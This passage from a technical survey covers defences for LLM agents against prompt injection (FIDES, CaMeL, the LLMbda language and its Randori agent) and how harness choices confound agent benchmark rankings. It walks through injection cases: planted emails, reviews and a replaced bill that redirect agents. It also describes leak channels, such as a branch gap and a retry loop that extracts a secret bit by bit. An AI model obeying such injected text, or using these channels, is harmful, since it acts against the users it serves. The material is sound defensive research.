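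The attacker can still affect what the manager reads, for example by injecting an instruction that makes the second model return an empty or false summary. The harness could require trusted message text as well, but then the agent couldn't send any summary of untrusted emails.

FIDES can also limit the second model's answer to a fixed list of options or to yes or no, as in the earlier example of a meeting request. Labels can record this format, so a policy may allow an untrusted yes or no to influence an action while blocking untrusted free text from doing so.

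In one AgentDojo task, the user wants to book a particular Paris hotel for January 11 to 15 if its rating is above 4. If the answer is restricted to yes or no, a planted review could cause an unwanted booking, but it couldn't change the hotel or the dates. The policy would have to allow the booking despite that risk. Costa and colleagues didn't use restricted formats in their tests, because they considered them unnecessary for most AgentDojo tasks.

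### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES in 2025 with GPT-4o and o1, two 2024 OpenAI models now well behind the best. No real attack succeeded against any of the planners when policies were enforced. Without policies, 21 attacks still succeeded against FIDES with GPT-4o, because the main model could read an untrusted variable and then act on it.

The next table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

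| Model and planner | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4o, basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-4o, FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |
| o1, basic, no policies | 70.0% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 87.6% |
| o1, basic, with policies | 48.0% | 75.0% | 37.5% | 17.1% |
| o1, FIDES, with policies | 64.5% | 68.0% | 56.2% | 54.3% |

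When policies were enforced, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1. It did worse than the basic planner on travel tasks, where the policies allowed most of the necessary calls anyway and hiding results only made the work harder.

Costa and colleagues conclude that FIDES approaches ideal performance with better models. The banking and Slack results fit this conclusion. On those tasks, FIDES with o1 completed about as many as are data independent, meaning that FIDES should be able to complete them under the policies. But the great majority of office and travel tasks are also data independent, and FIDES with o1 fell far short of completing that many.

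Many of the failures are refusals by design. Several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which is the behaviour an injection relies on. In one task that succeeded in an unexpected way, the user wanted a new password if there was a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o saw the amounts, which were trusted, but not the descriptions, which FIDES had hidden. It judged a transaction suspicious from its large amount alone and changed the password. The harness allowed this because the model had read only trusted data, although the model's judgement may have been poor.

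The perfect security result also depends on every field being labeled correctly. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Outside a benchmark, someone has to decide which sources to trust before knowing where attacks will come from, and an attack through a wrongly trusted source would pass every check.

### Fewer approvals

A comparison between a protected agent and one with no policies leaves out the user approvals that many real harnesses require. Kolluri and colleagues point out that programming assistants often need the user's permission for every action with consequences. A harness with labels can limit these requests to calls that break a policy.

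They ran AgentDojo without attacks, using o3-mini, and assumed that the user would approve every call in a successful run.

| Agent | Approvals in completed tasks | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Basic planner, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic planner with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

Prudentia extends FIDES by giving the model the labels and policies, so that the model can plan around them. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a text instead of approving each action. If an email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can approve the email once rather than ten separate calls. But a user who overlooks an injection in that email has also approved any actions the injection leads to.

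### Writing the program first

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM pattern with generated code. A trusted model receives the user's request and writes a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. For the project summary, the program might be:

```
1   emails = search_emails("Project X")
2   summary = ask_second_model("Summarize the progress", emails)
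3   send_email(to=manager_address, body=summary)
```

An interpreter then runs the program. Line 1 reads the attacker's email, but the program has already been written, so the email cannot add a fourth line. It may still change the values the program uses. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever the latest email names as project leader, the attacker could supply the address. CaMeL therefore also labels every value and checks policies before sensitive calls.

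Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, help to separate these two kinds of protection. They examined 144 pairs of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo's banking app. In 97 pairs, the attack needed a tool call or file that a program written for the user's task would never include. Writing the program first generally stops these attacks. In the other 47, the program could do what the attacker wanted, so the defence had to come from labels.

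There are exceptions even among the 97. One user asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of Garby and colleagues' runs without policy checks, CaMeL's model wrote a small interpreter with a command for each tool. The file's contents could then determine which tools were called, and the attack succeeded.

In reruns with policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed only 18 of 48 banking runs (37.5%) with each of the two models tested, about half its success rate without the checks. As with FIDES, strict labels prevented some tasks from being completed.

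CaMeL also uses more tokens and time, although the measurements vary a lot. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median AgentDojo task took 2.8 times the input tokens and 2.7 times the output tokens with GPT-4o. *DRIFT* (2025) measured about seven times the total tokens with GPT-4o-mini, while the share of completed tasks fell from 48.3% to 35.4%. In *ToolFence* (2026), the average run with Qwen3-max took 81.7 seconds instead of 6.3, because CaMeL called models repeatedly to write and run its code. All three papers propose rival defences, which gave the researchers a reason to look for CaMeL's weaknesses. *CapLite* (2026), which also proposes a rival, confirms that CaMeL is very secure even with small models. Only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded.

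Such designs cannot stop some attacks. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, and an attacker has replaced that bill with their own. The agent does what the user asked when it pays the attacker. Labels could prevent this only by blocking every payment based on an untrusted file, including payments of genuine bills. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successful attacks in CaMeL's original evaluation was of this kind. In the other, the agent only quoted a planted hotel review.

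### What the choice of calls reveals

Labels also protect secrets, but FIDES doesn't guarantee that an agent's choice of actions won't reveal them. Suppose an agent reads a confidential report and visits a supplier's public website only if the project is late. Even if the agent copies nothing from the report, the supplier can see the visit in its website statistics and, if it knows how the agent works, infer that the project is late.

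Costa and colleagues prove that their label-tracking loop can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which rules out copying secrets into public places but allows this kind of inference. The definition compares two sets of data, *d*₁ and *d*₂, that have the same public part but may have different secrets. Let *g* be the combined effect on the data of the calls that the agent makes when it starts with *d*₁. Explicit secrecy requires that

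```
if  d₁ =_public d₂   then   g(d₁) =_public g(d₂)
```

where =_public means that the public parts are equal. The same *g* appears on both sides, so the definition applies the calls from one run to both sets of data, even if the agent would have made different calls with *d*₂. In the example, *g* is a visit to the supplier's website. Its public effect is one visit whether the project is late or not, so the condition holds. If *g* instead posted the report on the website, the two reports would produce different pages, and the condition would fail.

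A stronger property, noninterference, would also rule out leaks through the choice of calls. Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive for their agents. In practice, an agent that had called a tool that may read secrets could no longer call any tool that may change something public. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a system for tracking private data on phones, make the same compromise, and argue that explicit secrecy together with rules on permitted calls stops most practical injections.

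The amount of information leaked depends on how many choices an outsider can observe. One yes-or-no choice reveals at most one bit, but 20 can distinguish 2^20 = 1,048,576 possibilities, enough to identify a six-digit code. An attacker would first need the main model to read the injected text, which FIDES normally hides from it. If the model did read the text, the attacker could use it to request a series of visits to public websites that together reveal the code. Each visit might be harmless and permitted, with no secret in its inputs.

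## A formal language for agent programs and what it proves

Costa and colleagues' proof of explicit secrecy covers one planning loop. Programmers can change the loop's tools but not its structure. CaMeL is more flexible because its model writes a new program for every request, but its designers proved nothing comparable about those programs. Garby and colleagues wanted a proof that covers any agent program, including code the model writes while the agent runs. They designed a small programming language, LLMbda, and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it.

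### Functions and conversations

LLMbda extends the lambda calculus, the language of functions that Liu also used to prove that a loop ends. For instance, λx. x + 1 is a function that adds 1 to its input. Writing an input after a function applies the function to that input, so (λx. x + 1) 5 means "replace x with 5 in x + 1", which gives 6. Programmers can build almost everything else from this step. For example, "let x = 5 in x + 1" is a more readable way to write the same application, and a loop is a function that applies itself again.

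LLMbda adds a conversation, which the program passes along from step to step. Four operations read or change it:

| Operation | Effect on the conversation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| send *e* | Adds the value of *e* as a message | Empty |
| recv | Samples a reply from the model and adds it | The result of running the reply |
| fork *e* | Runs *e*, then restores the conversation from before | The value of *e* |
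| clear | Deletes all messages | Empty |

The symbol @ stands for a send followed by a recv, so @"What is 2 + 3?" sends that question to the model and returns its answer.

Forking lets a program ask several questions from the same starting point. One example program explains British postcodes to the model at length, then forks the conversation for each of three addresses and asks for the postcode. In each fork, the model sees the explanation but not the other two addresses.

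A fork that begins with `clear` gives the model an empty conversation. A programmer can use this to build the tool-less second model that reads untrusted text in FIDES and CaMeL. Those two systems always split the work between two models, whereas an LLMbda programmer decides where a split is useful.

### Replies that run as code

The recv operation parses every model reply as LLMbda code and runs it. If the model replies "6", the result is the number 6. If the model replies with a function, the program can call that function, which may use tools or query the model again.

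No model has seen LLMbda in training, so models often make syntax errors. A program can handle these with a retry loop, shown here in simplified form:

```
1   retry(round, prompt) =
2       if round > 5 then "gave up"
3       else let reply = @prompt in
4           if reply.ok then reply.value
5           else retry(round + 1, "Error: " + reply.error + ". Try again.")
```

The program queries the model (line 3) and returns the value if the reply is valid code (line 4). Otherwise it sends the error message back as the next prompt (line 5), and stops after five attempts (line 2). When Garby and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 for a factorial function, the model produced valid code on the third attempt.

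Running the code in a model's reply is risky if the model has read an attacker's text. LLMbda therefore labels replies much as Costa and colleagues' loop does. It also runs the code in a reply under the conversation's label, so everything the code computes is at least as restricted as the text the model had read. The proof does not depend on what the replies contain or how the interpreter parses them, so it holds even if an attacker writes the entire reply.

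### The meaning of a program

Model replies are random, so the same program can end in different ways. The formal meaning of an LLMbda program is a list of its possible final states with their probabilities. A final state consists of the final conversation and the value the program returns.

Take a program that twice asks the model to flip a coin with a 30% chance of heads, then returns the number of heads. If the model follows the instruction perfectly, there are four final states:

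| Replies | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 2 | 0.3 · 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Tails, heads | 1 | 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.21 |
| Tails, tails | 0 | 0.7 · 0.7 = 0.49 |

The two middle rows have the same value but different conversations. If the program requests each flip in a fork, every run ends with an empty conversation, so those rows become a single final state with probability 0.42.

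These probabilities add up to 1, but for some programs the total is lower. Suppose the program runs forever whenever the first flip is tails. Then only the first two rows remain, and they add up to 0.3. The missing 0.7 is the chance that the program never finishes. A run that the interpreter blocks for security reasons doesn't reach a final state either, so it also counts towards the missing probability.

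### Noninterference

A program satisfies noninterference if, whenever two runs differ only in inputs that an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer sees the same results in both. Barthe (2026), in *Formalization of security*, credits the idea to Goguen and Meseguer and gives its two basic uses: keeping secrets out of public results, and keeping untrusted data from affecting trusted results. In the second use, the observer sees only trusted data, and the hidden input is whatever the attacker may have written.

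Garby and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to find an email about a meeting and send a reminder. An attacker has added a note to the email that asks the agent to send a cancellation instead. An ordinary tool-calling agent with GPT-4o sent the cancellation. In another version, the model writes the program before the agent opens the email, and the tool for sending mail accepts only a trusted subject and body. This agent sent the reminder. By noninterference, no change to the email could have altered the subject or body that passed the check. But the recipient's address is untrusted because the program takes it from the email, so an attacker could still redirect the reminder.

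For programs with random results, the strictest version of noninterference requires every visible result, and the chance of never finishing, to have the same probability whatever the hidden data is. LLMbda can't meet this requirement because it enforces its rules by blocking runs. The theorem therefore allows hidden data to affect whether a program finishes, but nothing else that the observer sees.

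This exception is surprisingly hard to define. Garby and colleagues tried ignoring unfinished runs and requiring the finished ones to have the same distribution, but they found that this definition rejects programs it should allow. For example, suppose a program flips a fair coin and returns the result, except that after tails it runs forever if a secret bit is 1. Half of the finished runs return heads when the bit is 0, but all of them do when it is 1. The program would fail the test even though the secret affects only whether it finishes.

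### Compatible distributions

The definition that works asks whether the two distributions could become equal if more of the runs finished. Two distributions μ and ν are compatible if there is a third, ω, such that

```
μ(x) ≤ ω(x)  and  ν(x) ≤ ω(x)  for every result x,   and   Σ ω(x) ≤ 1
```

The smallest candidate for ω gives each result the larger of its two probabilities, so the distributions are compatible exactly when these larger values add up to at most 1.

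Suppose a program has two visible results, A and B, and its input includes a secret bit:

| | A | B | Never finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret is 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Secret is 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Larger value | 0.5 | 0.5 | |

The larger values add up to 1, so the distributions are compatible. If the unfinished runs in the top row had all returned B, and those in the next row had all returned A, both rows would be 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B.

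The distributions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5) are not compatible, because the larger values for each outcome, 0.7 and 0.5, add up to 1.2, which is more than 1. Every run finishes in both cases, so unfinished runs can't account for the difference. For programs that always finish, compatible distributions have to be equal.

The theorem for LLMbda is that if two inputs differ only in what an observer can't see, the two distributions of results that the observer sees are compatible. Garby and colleagues call this termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference. They later found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property in 2011 for much simpler programs.

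Compatibility also limits how far apart the visible results can be:

```
½ · Σ |μ(x) − ν(x)|  ≤  average chance of never finishing
```

For the distributions in the table, the left side is ½ · (0.1 + 0.2) = 0.15. The right side is (0.2 + 0.1)/2, which is also 0.15, so this program differs as much as the theorem allows.

The bound follows from the fact that |a − b| is twice the larger number minus the sum of both. Adding this up over all results gives

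```
½ · Σ |μ − ν|  =  Σ max(μ, ν) − (Σ μ + Σ ν)/2  ≤  1 − (Σ μ + Σ ν)/2
```

and the last expression is the average chance of never finishing. The two sides are equal whenever the larger values add up to exactly 1, as they do here.

So the guarantee is strong for an agent that nearly always finishes. If 1% of runs never finish, the distance is at most 0.01. If the interpreter blocks half of the runs, the limit is 0.5, which permits a large leak.

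### Blocking a run that hasn't leaked anything

One of the examples from Garby and colleagues has a prompt that depends on a secret. With slightly different wording, it is:

```
1   @"Remember that x is false."
2   if secret then @"Change x to true."
3   @"What is x?"
```

If the secret is true, the interpreter stops the program at line 2, before sending the prompt. Nothing would leak in that run if the interpreter instead sent the prompt, labeled the conversation as secret from then on, and hid the final answer from the public.

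The leak would occur when the secret is false. Line 2 then does nothing, so the conversation and the answer "false" stay public, and anyone who sees a public answer can infer that the secret is false. The interpreter can't fix this during that run because it never executes the prompt that would have changed the label, so it has to block the run where the secret is true. In general, code that runs because of a secret may not add to a public conversation.

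Without the block, the observer gets a public "false" in one case and a hidden answer in the other, each with probability 1. Taking the larger probability for each outcome gives a total of 2, so the distributions aren't compatible. With the block, one case gives "false" with probability 1 and the other gives nothing, so the distributions are compatible.

The observer can still learn the secret by noticing that no answer arrives. But a blocked program has ended, so it can't test the next bit of a longer secret. To extract more, someone would have to restart the program from outside.

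CaMeL has a gap where this rule applies. When a program changes a variable inside a branch that depends on a secret, CaMeL makes the variable's label stricter only if the branch runs. If the branch doesn't run, the variable keeps its old value and its public label, so a later step can treat it as public even though the unchanged value reveals something about the secret. Researchers have known of this kind of leak since the 1970s.

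An attacker could use CaMeL's retry loop to repeat a one-bit leak until it reveals the whole secret. The loop is ordinary Python code outside the part that tracks labels, so every attempt starts with a clean label, even though it depends on the result of the last one. Garby and colleagues also found that inserting an untrusted value into a piece of text can make it trusted. They found these gaps by studying CaMeL's code, and none let an attack through in the banking tests.

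### How the proof works

To prove that two distributions are compatible, it is enough to find a distribution ω at least as large as both. Garby and colleagues get ω from a second, imaginary interpreter, which runs a program normally until a step would depend on something the observer can't see. It then skips that step and returns an empty value.

The proof needs three facts about the imaginary interpreter:

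- It gives every visible result at least as high a probability as the real one does, because a skipped step can't run forever or get blocked.
- It gives the same distribution for any two inputs that differ only in hidden data, because it never uses that data.
- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

If μ₀ and μ₁ are the real distributions for the two inputs, and ω₀ and ω₁ are the imaginary ones, then

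```
μ₀  ≤  ω₀  =  ω₁  ≥  μ₁
```

so ω₀ is the distribution that the definition requires.

The idea is simple, but the proof has to cover all 76 rules of the imaginary interpreter. Garby and colleagues wrote the proof in Lean, so a computer has checked every step. It uses only Lean's standard axioms.

The interpreter that runs LLMbda programs is also written in Lean, and another theorem connects it to the formal definition of what programs mean. The theorem treats the model as a table with a reply for every possible conversation at every call. Once the table is fixed, the interpreter is deterministic. If each reply in the table is drawn independently from the model's distribution, the interpreter's results have exactly the probabilities given by the formal definition. In real use, the interpreter instead gets each reply from a model over the internet.

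Without such a theorem, the formal language may not match the software people use. *PerMIT* (2026), which has theorems in Lean about the long-term memory of agents, notes that no computer has checked whether its formal model matches the description in the paper. For LLMbda, Garby and colleagues believe they have built the first agent harness with computer-checked security theorems about the running program itself. The proof does not cover the small piece of code that contacts the model over the network.

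### Deliberate exceptions

An agent that never acted on untrusted data would be of little use. LLMbda therefore has an operation called endorse, which marks an untrusted value as trusted.

In one example, the agent replies to an email and puts the email's category in the subject line. An isolated model reads the email and picks the category, so the category is untrusted and the mail tool would reject it. The program checks that the category is on a fixed list, then endorses it. If the list has eight categories, an attacker who controls the email can choose among eight subject lines, which is three bits of influence.

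A label in LLMbda has one part for trust and one for secrecy, and `endorse` changes only the trust part. A second theorem shows that no use of `endorse` can leak a secret, whatever the attacker writes.

There is no equally strong theorem about trust. An endorsement has no effect in code that runs under an untrusted label, so an attacker can't write code that endorses itself. But if the program endorses the attacker's text and then asks the model to write code based on it, that code runs as trusted and its endorsements take effect. Garby and colleagues describe a stricter version that marks every endorsed value and blocks endorsing it again.

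### The banking test

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent called Randori in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks to see whether agents can do useful work under these rules.

Randori has the model test its program in a mock bank, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text. Once the program runs without errors, the model writes a final version for the real account. An ordinary retry loop wouldn't work with real data. If a program reads an untrusted file and fails, the error message depends on the file, so a new program based on that message would also be untrusted and the tools would refuse its payments. Testing in the mock bank also prevents retries from repeating a real payment. The drawback is that Randori can't recover if the final version fails.

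The table gives the share of tasks completed without an attack. Each figure comes from 48 runs, three for each of 16 tasks.

| Agent | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randori | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori without endorse | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |
| CaMeL without policy checks | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL with policy checks | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |

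Randori, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL did without checks. The margins of error are around 20 percentage points, so either could be moderately better.

Randori's large lead over CaMeL with checks comes only partly from better label tracking. Its tools also have somewhat looser policies than CaMeL's, and its model may write endorsements into the program, which waive some of the checks. Without endorsements, Randori's success rate fell by 10 to 13 points.

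Attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. Both runs used GPT-5.2, and in both the attacker replaced the bill that the user wanted paid, a trick that had also worked against CaMeL. The program had endorsed the payment details, as the task required. Without endorsements, this attack failed, but so did payments of genuine bills.

These numbers are a poor measure of the theorem's value because the benchmark's attacks are too weak. Even with CaMeL's policy checks off, only 5 attacks succeeded in the 622 runs that finished. The theorem matters more for attacks that nobody has thought to include in a benchmark.

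### What the theorem leaves out

Noninterference doesn't require the agent to do its task correctly. An agent that always sends the rent to the wrong account satisfies it, as long as the attacker's text doesn't influence the choice of account. Similarly, a model that misreads half its tasks could still get a perfect score against injections.

The guarantee depends on the developer labelling every source correctly, as with FIDES, and putting a check in every tool that can do harm.

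When a program uses endorsements, the outcome depends on how careful its author is, and in Randori the author is a language model. The model writes the endorsements before it sees any untrusted data, so an attacker cannot request one. But the language does not stop an overly permissive model from endorsing everything it reads. Garby and colleagues suggest that software could check each program for this before it runs, but they leave that for future work.

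Some limits come from how LLMbda represents the outside world. All data sources are part of the program, and the bank account is a value that the program updates and returns, so a blocked run produces nothing. A real agent, however, may already have sent an email when the interpreter blocks its next step. The theorem also ignores how long a run takes, which an observer may be able to measure. And it assumes that each reply depends only on the current conversation. If a company's model remembered other conversations, a secret could pass from one to another without any label.

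### Other things to prove about a harness

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness from Amazon that is also written in Lean, but its theorems are about permissions rather than the flow of data. For example, a sub-agent can't start with more permissions than the agent that created it. Another theorem shows that an agent and all its descendants together can't exceed the first agent's budget. A tool for reading files can't name a path outside the agent's own folders, although the harness has to check shortcuts between folders during the run.

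These guarantees hold however the agent handles data, so no one has to label the data. But if an agent may both read a private project and use the internet, they don't stop it from publishing the project. Eisenach and colleagues suggest splitting such work between two agents that can only exchange short messages, and leave data labels for future work.

Tight permissions hurt performance here too. On 37 terminal tasks with Claude Opus 5, L3M solved 41.7% within three attempts when the agent had a shell, and 27.0% when it had only tools whose effects the harness could undo or limit in advance. Claude Code, with all its permission checks off, solved 59.5%. Eisenach and colleagues attribute the gap between the two harnesses to L3M's lack of tuning.

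A very different formal model leaves out the program altogether. Jia, Kawaharazuka and Okada (2026), in *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling*, describe an agent only by the text it puts in front of the model, which they write as a sequence of functions that return pieces of text. This makes it easy to compare designs. They had expected ReAct to differ greatly from MLDT, a 2024 agent that divides tasks into smaller ones. In slightly simplified form, the inputs for the next action are:

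```
ReAct:  instructions · history · observations · "Perform an action." · latest reasoning
MLDT:   instructions · history · initial plan · observations · "Perform an action."
```

The main difference is that ReAct adds new reasoning before every action, while MLDT adds a plan that it made at the start.

This notation can't express a label, a permission or a refused tool call, because Jia and colleagues deliberately exclude what happens inside the program. Their mathematical propositions are about distances between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. They use these distances to find parts of a prompt worth reusing. Their own agents did up to 32 percentage points better on the hardest versions of a puzzle in which a monkey must stack boxes to reach a banana.

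LLMbda, by contrast, can show that an attacker's text has no effect on a payment, but not which prompt will get the task done. Garby and colleagues write that they found it impossible to predict in the abstract how a model would respond to a prompt, and built their first interpreter to try things out. The other notation also requires experiments. The inputs for ReAct and MLDT look almost the same when written in it, but on the hard version of the basic monkey puzzle, ReAct succeeded in 53 of 100 attempts and MLDT in none.

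## What belongs to the model and what to the loop

When a company reports that its model solved 70% of a benchmark, the model was only one part of the agent that solved those tasks. The score can be written as *B*(*M*, *H*), where *M* is the model and *H* is the harness. A leaderboard that ranks models by this score treats it as depending on *M* alone.

In one extreme case, it hardly depended on *M*. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*. The agent has to download every page of some trade records, remove duplicates, retry failed requests and submit the result. Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness retried requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, so the models had almost nothing to get wrong. The problem was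 even harder to see because the scoring program checked only the form of a submission and gave invented records the same score as correct ones.

The researchers then left these jobs to the model and compared each submission with the true records. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages of eight models now ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-7B. They conclude that a score can be credited to the model only if

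```
D_claimed ⊆ D_model
```

which means that every decision the benchmark claims to test is one that the harness leaves to the model. This is necessary but not sufficient. Llama-3.3-70B fetched about 83% of the records when the harness handled the paperwork, and scored zero without that help because it submitted an empty file. Its zero therefore says little about how it deals with failed requests.

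### What a fair comparison holds fixed

In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a minimal test with two models and two harnesses. All four combinations attempt the same tasks in the same order, with the same computing environment, scoring program, model settings and stopping rules. Using two harnesses shows whether the models' ranking changes with the harness, which a test with only one cannot show.

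The way timed-out runs are scored can change which harness does better. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, compared their own harness, Mingbird, with a minimal one called pi. With one of the models, Mingbird scored 0.762 and pi 0.714 when runs that hit the time limit counted as zero. When Wang and Huang instead scored the files those runs had left behind, pi scored 0.869 and Mingbird 0.841.

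Tools are harder to hold fixed, because they are part of the harness. Someone choosing between two products wants each one tested with its own tools. But a test of the loop itself has to give both harnesses the same tools, or nobody can tell whether the loop or the tools made the difference.

The largest result in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) has this problem. Starace published his predictions and methods before collecting data, then ran five models in three harnesses on 139 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, with three attempts per question. One harness was a ReAct loop. Another had the model take turns as planner, actor and reviewer. The third had it write a plan, then carry it out in a fresh conversation. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 84% in the harness with a reviewer and 56% in the ReAct loop, a gap of 28 points.

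That figure leaves out runs broken by a software fault that mostly affected the two planning harnesses. Counting those runs as failures makes the gap 14 points. Part of the gap may also come from the tools, because the ReAct harness had a web browser where the others had a search tool, and it had no text editor. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, so comparing them shows the effect of the loop more clearly. The difference between them was about 11 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on the harder questions (86.0% with the plan-first harness and 75.2% with the reviewer), but less than one point for GPT-5.5 on the easier ones (84.9% and 84.3%).

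### Gaps on leaderboards and in controlled tests

Public leaderboards show even larger gaps. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in a general-purpose harness. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, respectively. They caution that different teams built the harnesses with different budgets, and that the harnesses differ in many ways, so the public data can't show which component made the difference. SWE-agent was also designed for this kind of task.

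A controlled test compared three versions of a harness by running three models on 100 SWE-bench tasks, twice each, with a limit of 50 steps. The minimal version had no retries, checks or compression of the conversation. The improved version added compression and retries. The full version also checked the model's work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
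|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

The variance of these nine scores splits into three parts:

```
total  =  model averages + harness averages + interaction
19.04  =  0.56           + 16.67            + 1.81
```

The interaction is the variance left after accounting for the average effect of each model and each harness. It includes noise and any tendency of particular models to suit particular harnesses. In this table, the harness accounts for 88% of the variance and the model for 3%.

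Those shares depend heavily on which models and harnesses were compared. The researchers picked models with similar leaderboard scores and designed the harnesses to be different, so the harness was bound to look important. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They also point out that the ranking changes from column to column. Each model comes first in one column, but Kimi K2.6 leads the middle one by only half a point, or one attempt out of 200.

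Zhang, Motaali and colleagues are more careful about noise in their test of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark. They ran three models in each of its four built-in harnesses, on 15 tasks per combination. Switching the harness changed a model's score by up to 0.267, or four of the 15 tasks. With one attempt per task, chance could produce a gap of about that size, and none of the differences they tested was statistically significant.

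Some changes to a harness barely affect success. For instance, the three sets of tools that Yang and colleagues gave to Claude Code and Codex led to nearly equal pass rates.

### Whether a ranking survives a new harness

A harness that helps every model equally raises their scores without changing their ranking. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often this happens, using almost 30,000 runs from nine benchmarks. Its measure is close to 1 if two harnesses would rank the same models the same way on the same tasks, and close to 0 if the rankings would have little in common.

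The estimate was 0.85 (95% interval 0.63 to 0.95) for CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and 0.15 (0.00 to 0.58) for Online-Mind2Web, a set of web tasks. Both estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, but the intervals don't overlap, so a ranking from one benchmark can be much more portable than a ranking from another.

Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem. With unlimited tasks and *h* harnesses, the reliability of a ranking of models approaches

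```
σ²_model / (σ²_model + σ²_fit / h)
```

Here σ²_model is the variance between models that persists across harnesses, and σ²_fit is the variance that arises because some models suit some harnesses better. If the two are equal, the reliability of a benchmark with two harnesses can't exceed 1/(1 + ½) = 0.67, however many tasks it has. With ten harnesses the ceiling is 0.91. For Online-Mind2Web, Hardy and colleagues calculate that unlimited tasks would raise reliability only from 0.148 to 0.153.

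Rankings of complete agents from the same data are very reliable, at 0.94 or higher on every benchmark. A leaderboard can therefore be useful for choosing a combination of model and harness even when it is a bad guide to which model is better.

Similar totals can also hide large differences between harnesses. *What Compact MoE Models Reveal About Coding Harnesses* (2026) reports that a Qwen model solved nearly the same number of software problems in two harnesses, but that the problems it solved were substantially different. Often the model produced a patch in both harnesses, but only one patch was correct.

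Zhang, Xu and colleagues want every benchmark result to come with a "harness card" that lists the tools, limits, rules for shortening the conversation, retries, checks and permissions. Benchmarks that compare models would run every model either in one published harness or in each of several harnesses.

A single standard harness would favour the models that suit it, although it would be simpler. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 had their highest average scores in Codex, while MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7 had theirs in OpenCode. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept that separating an agent's parts is artificial for someone choosing an agent, since people use whole agents, but they don't accept this objection for a table presented as a ranking of models. A card can show that two scores come from different harnesses, but only a grid can show how many points the harness was worth.

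### Whether better models need the harness less

If capable models can manage their own context, retries and checks, the choice of harness should matter less over time, and on SWE-bench it seems to. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares leaderboard results for more elaborate harnesses with those for mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model little more than a command line. OpenHands scored 13.6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only 5.5 points higher with the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet. Another harness added 10.4 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 7.5 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 5.6 with Claude 4 Opus, the strongest of the three models.

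Hu and colleagues also ran ten models themselves in OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, with the same limits on steps and time in both harnesses. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, OpenCode's lead fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among the DeepSeek models, OpenCode barely helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and led by only 0.6 points with the strongest.

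The pattern reversed on open-ended tasks. In ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program from scratch, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. Hu and colleagues suggest that fixing a reported bug follows a fairly set routine that models may have been trained on, whereas a larger project leaves more for a good harness to organize.

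They then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time. Tools for reading and editing files raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points, and sub-agents designed for ProgramBench raised it by 5.9. General-purpose sub-agents lowered the score. The most useful addition therefore contained advice about the benchmark, so some of the improvement that seems to come from a better loop may come from task knowledge that the programmers put into it.

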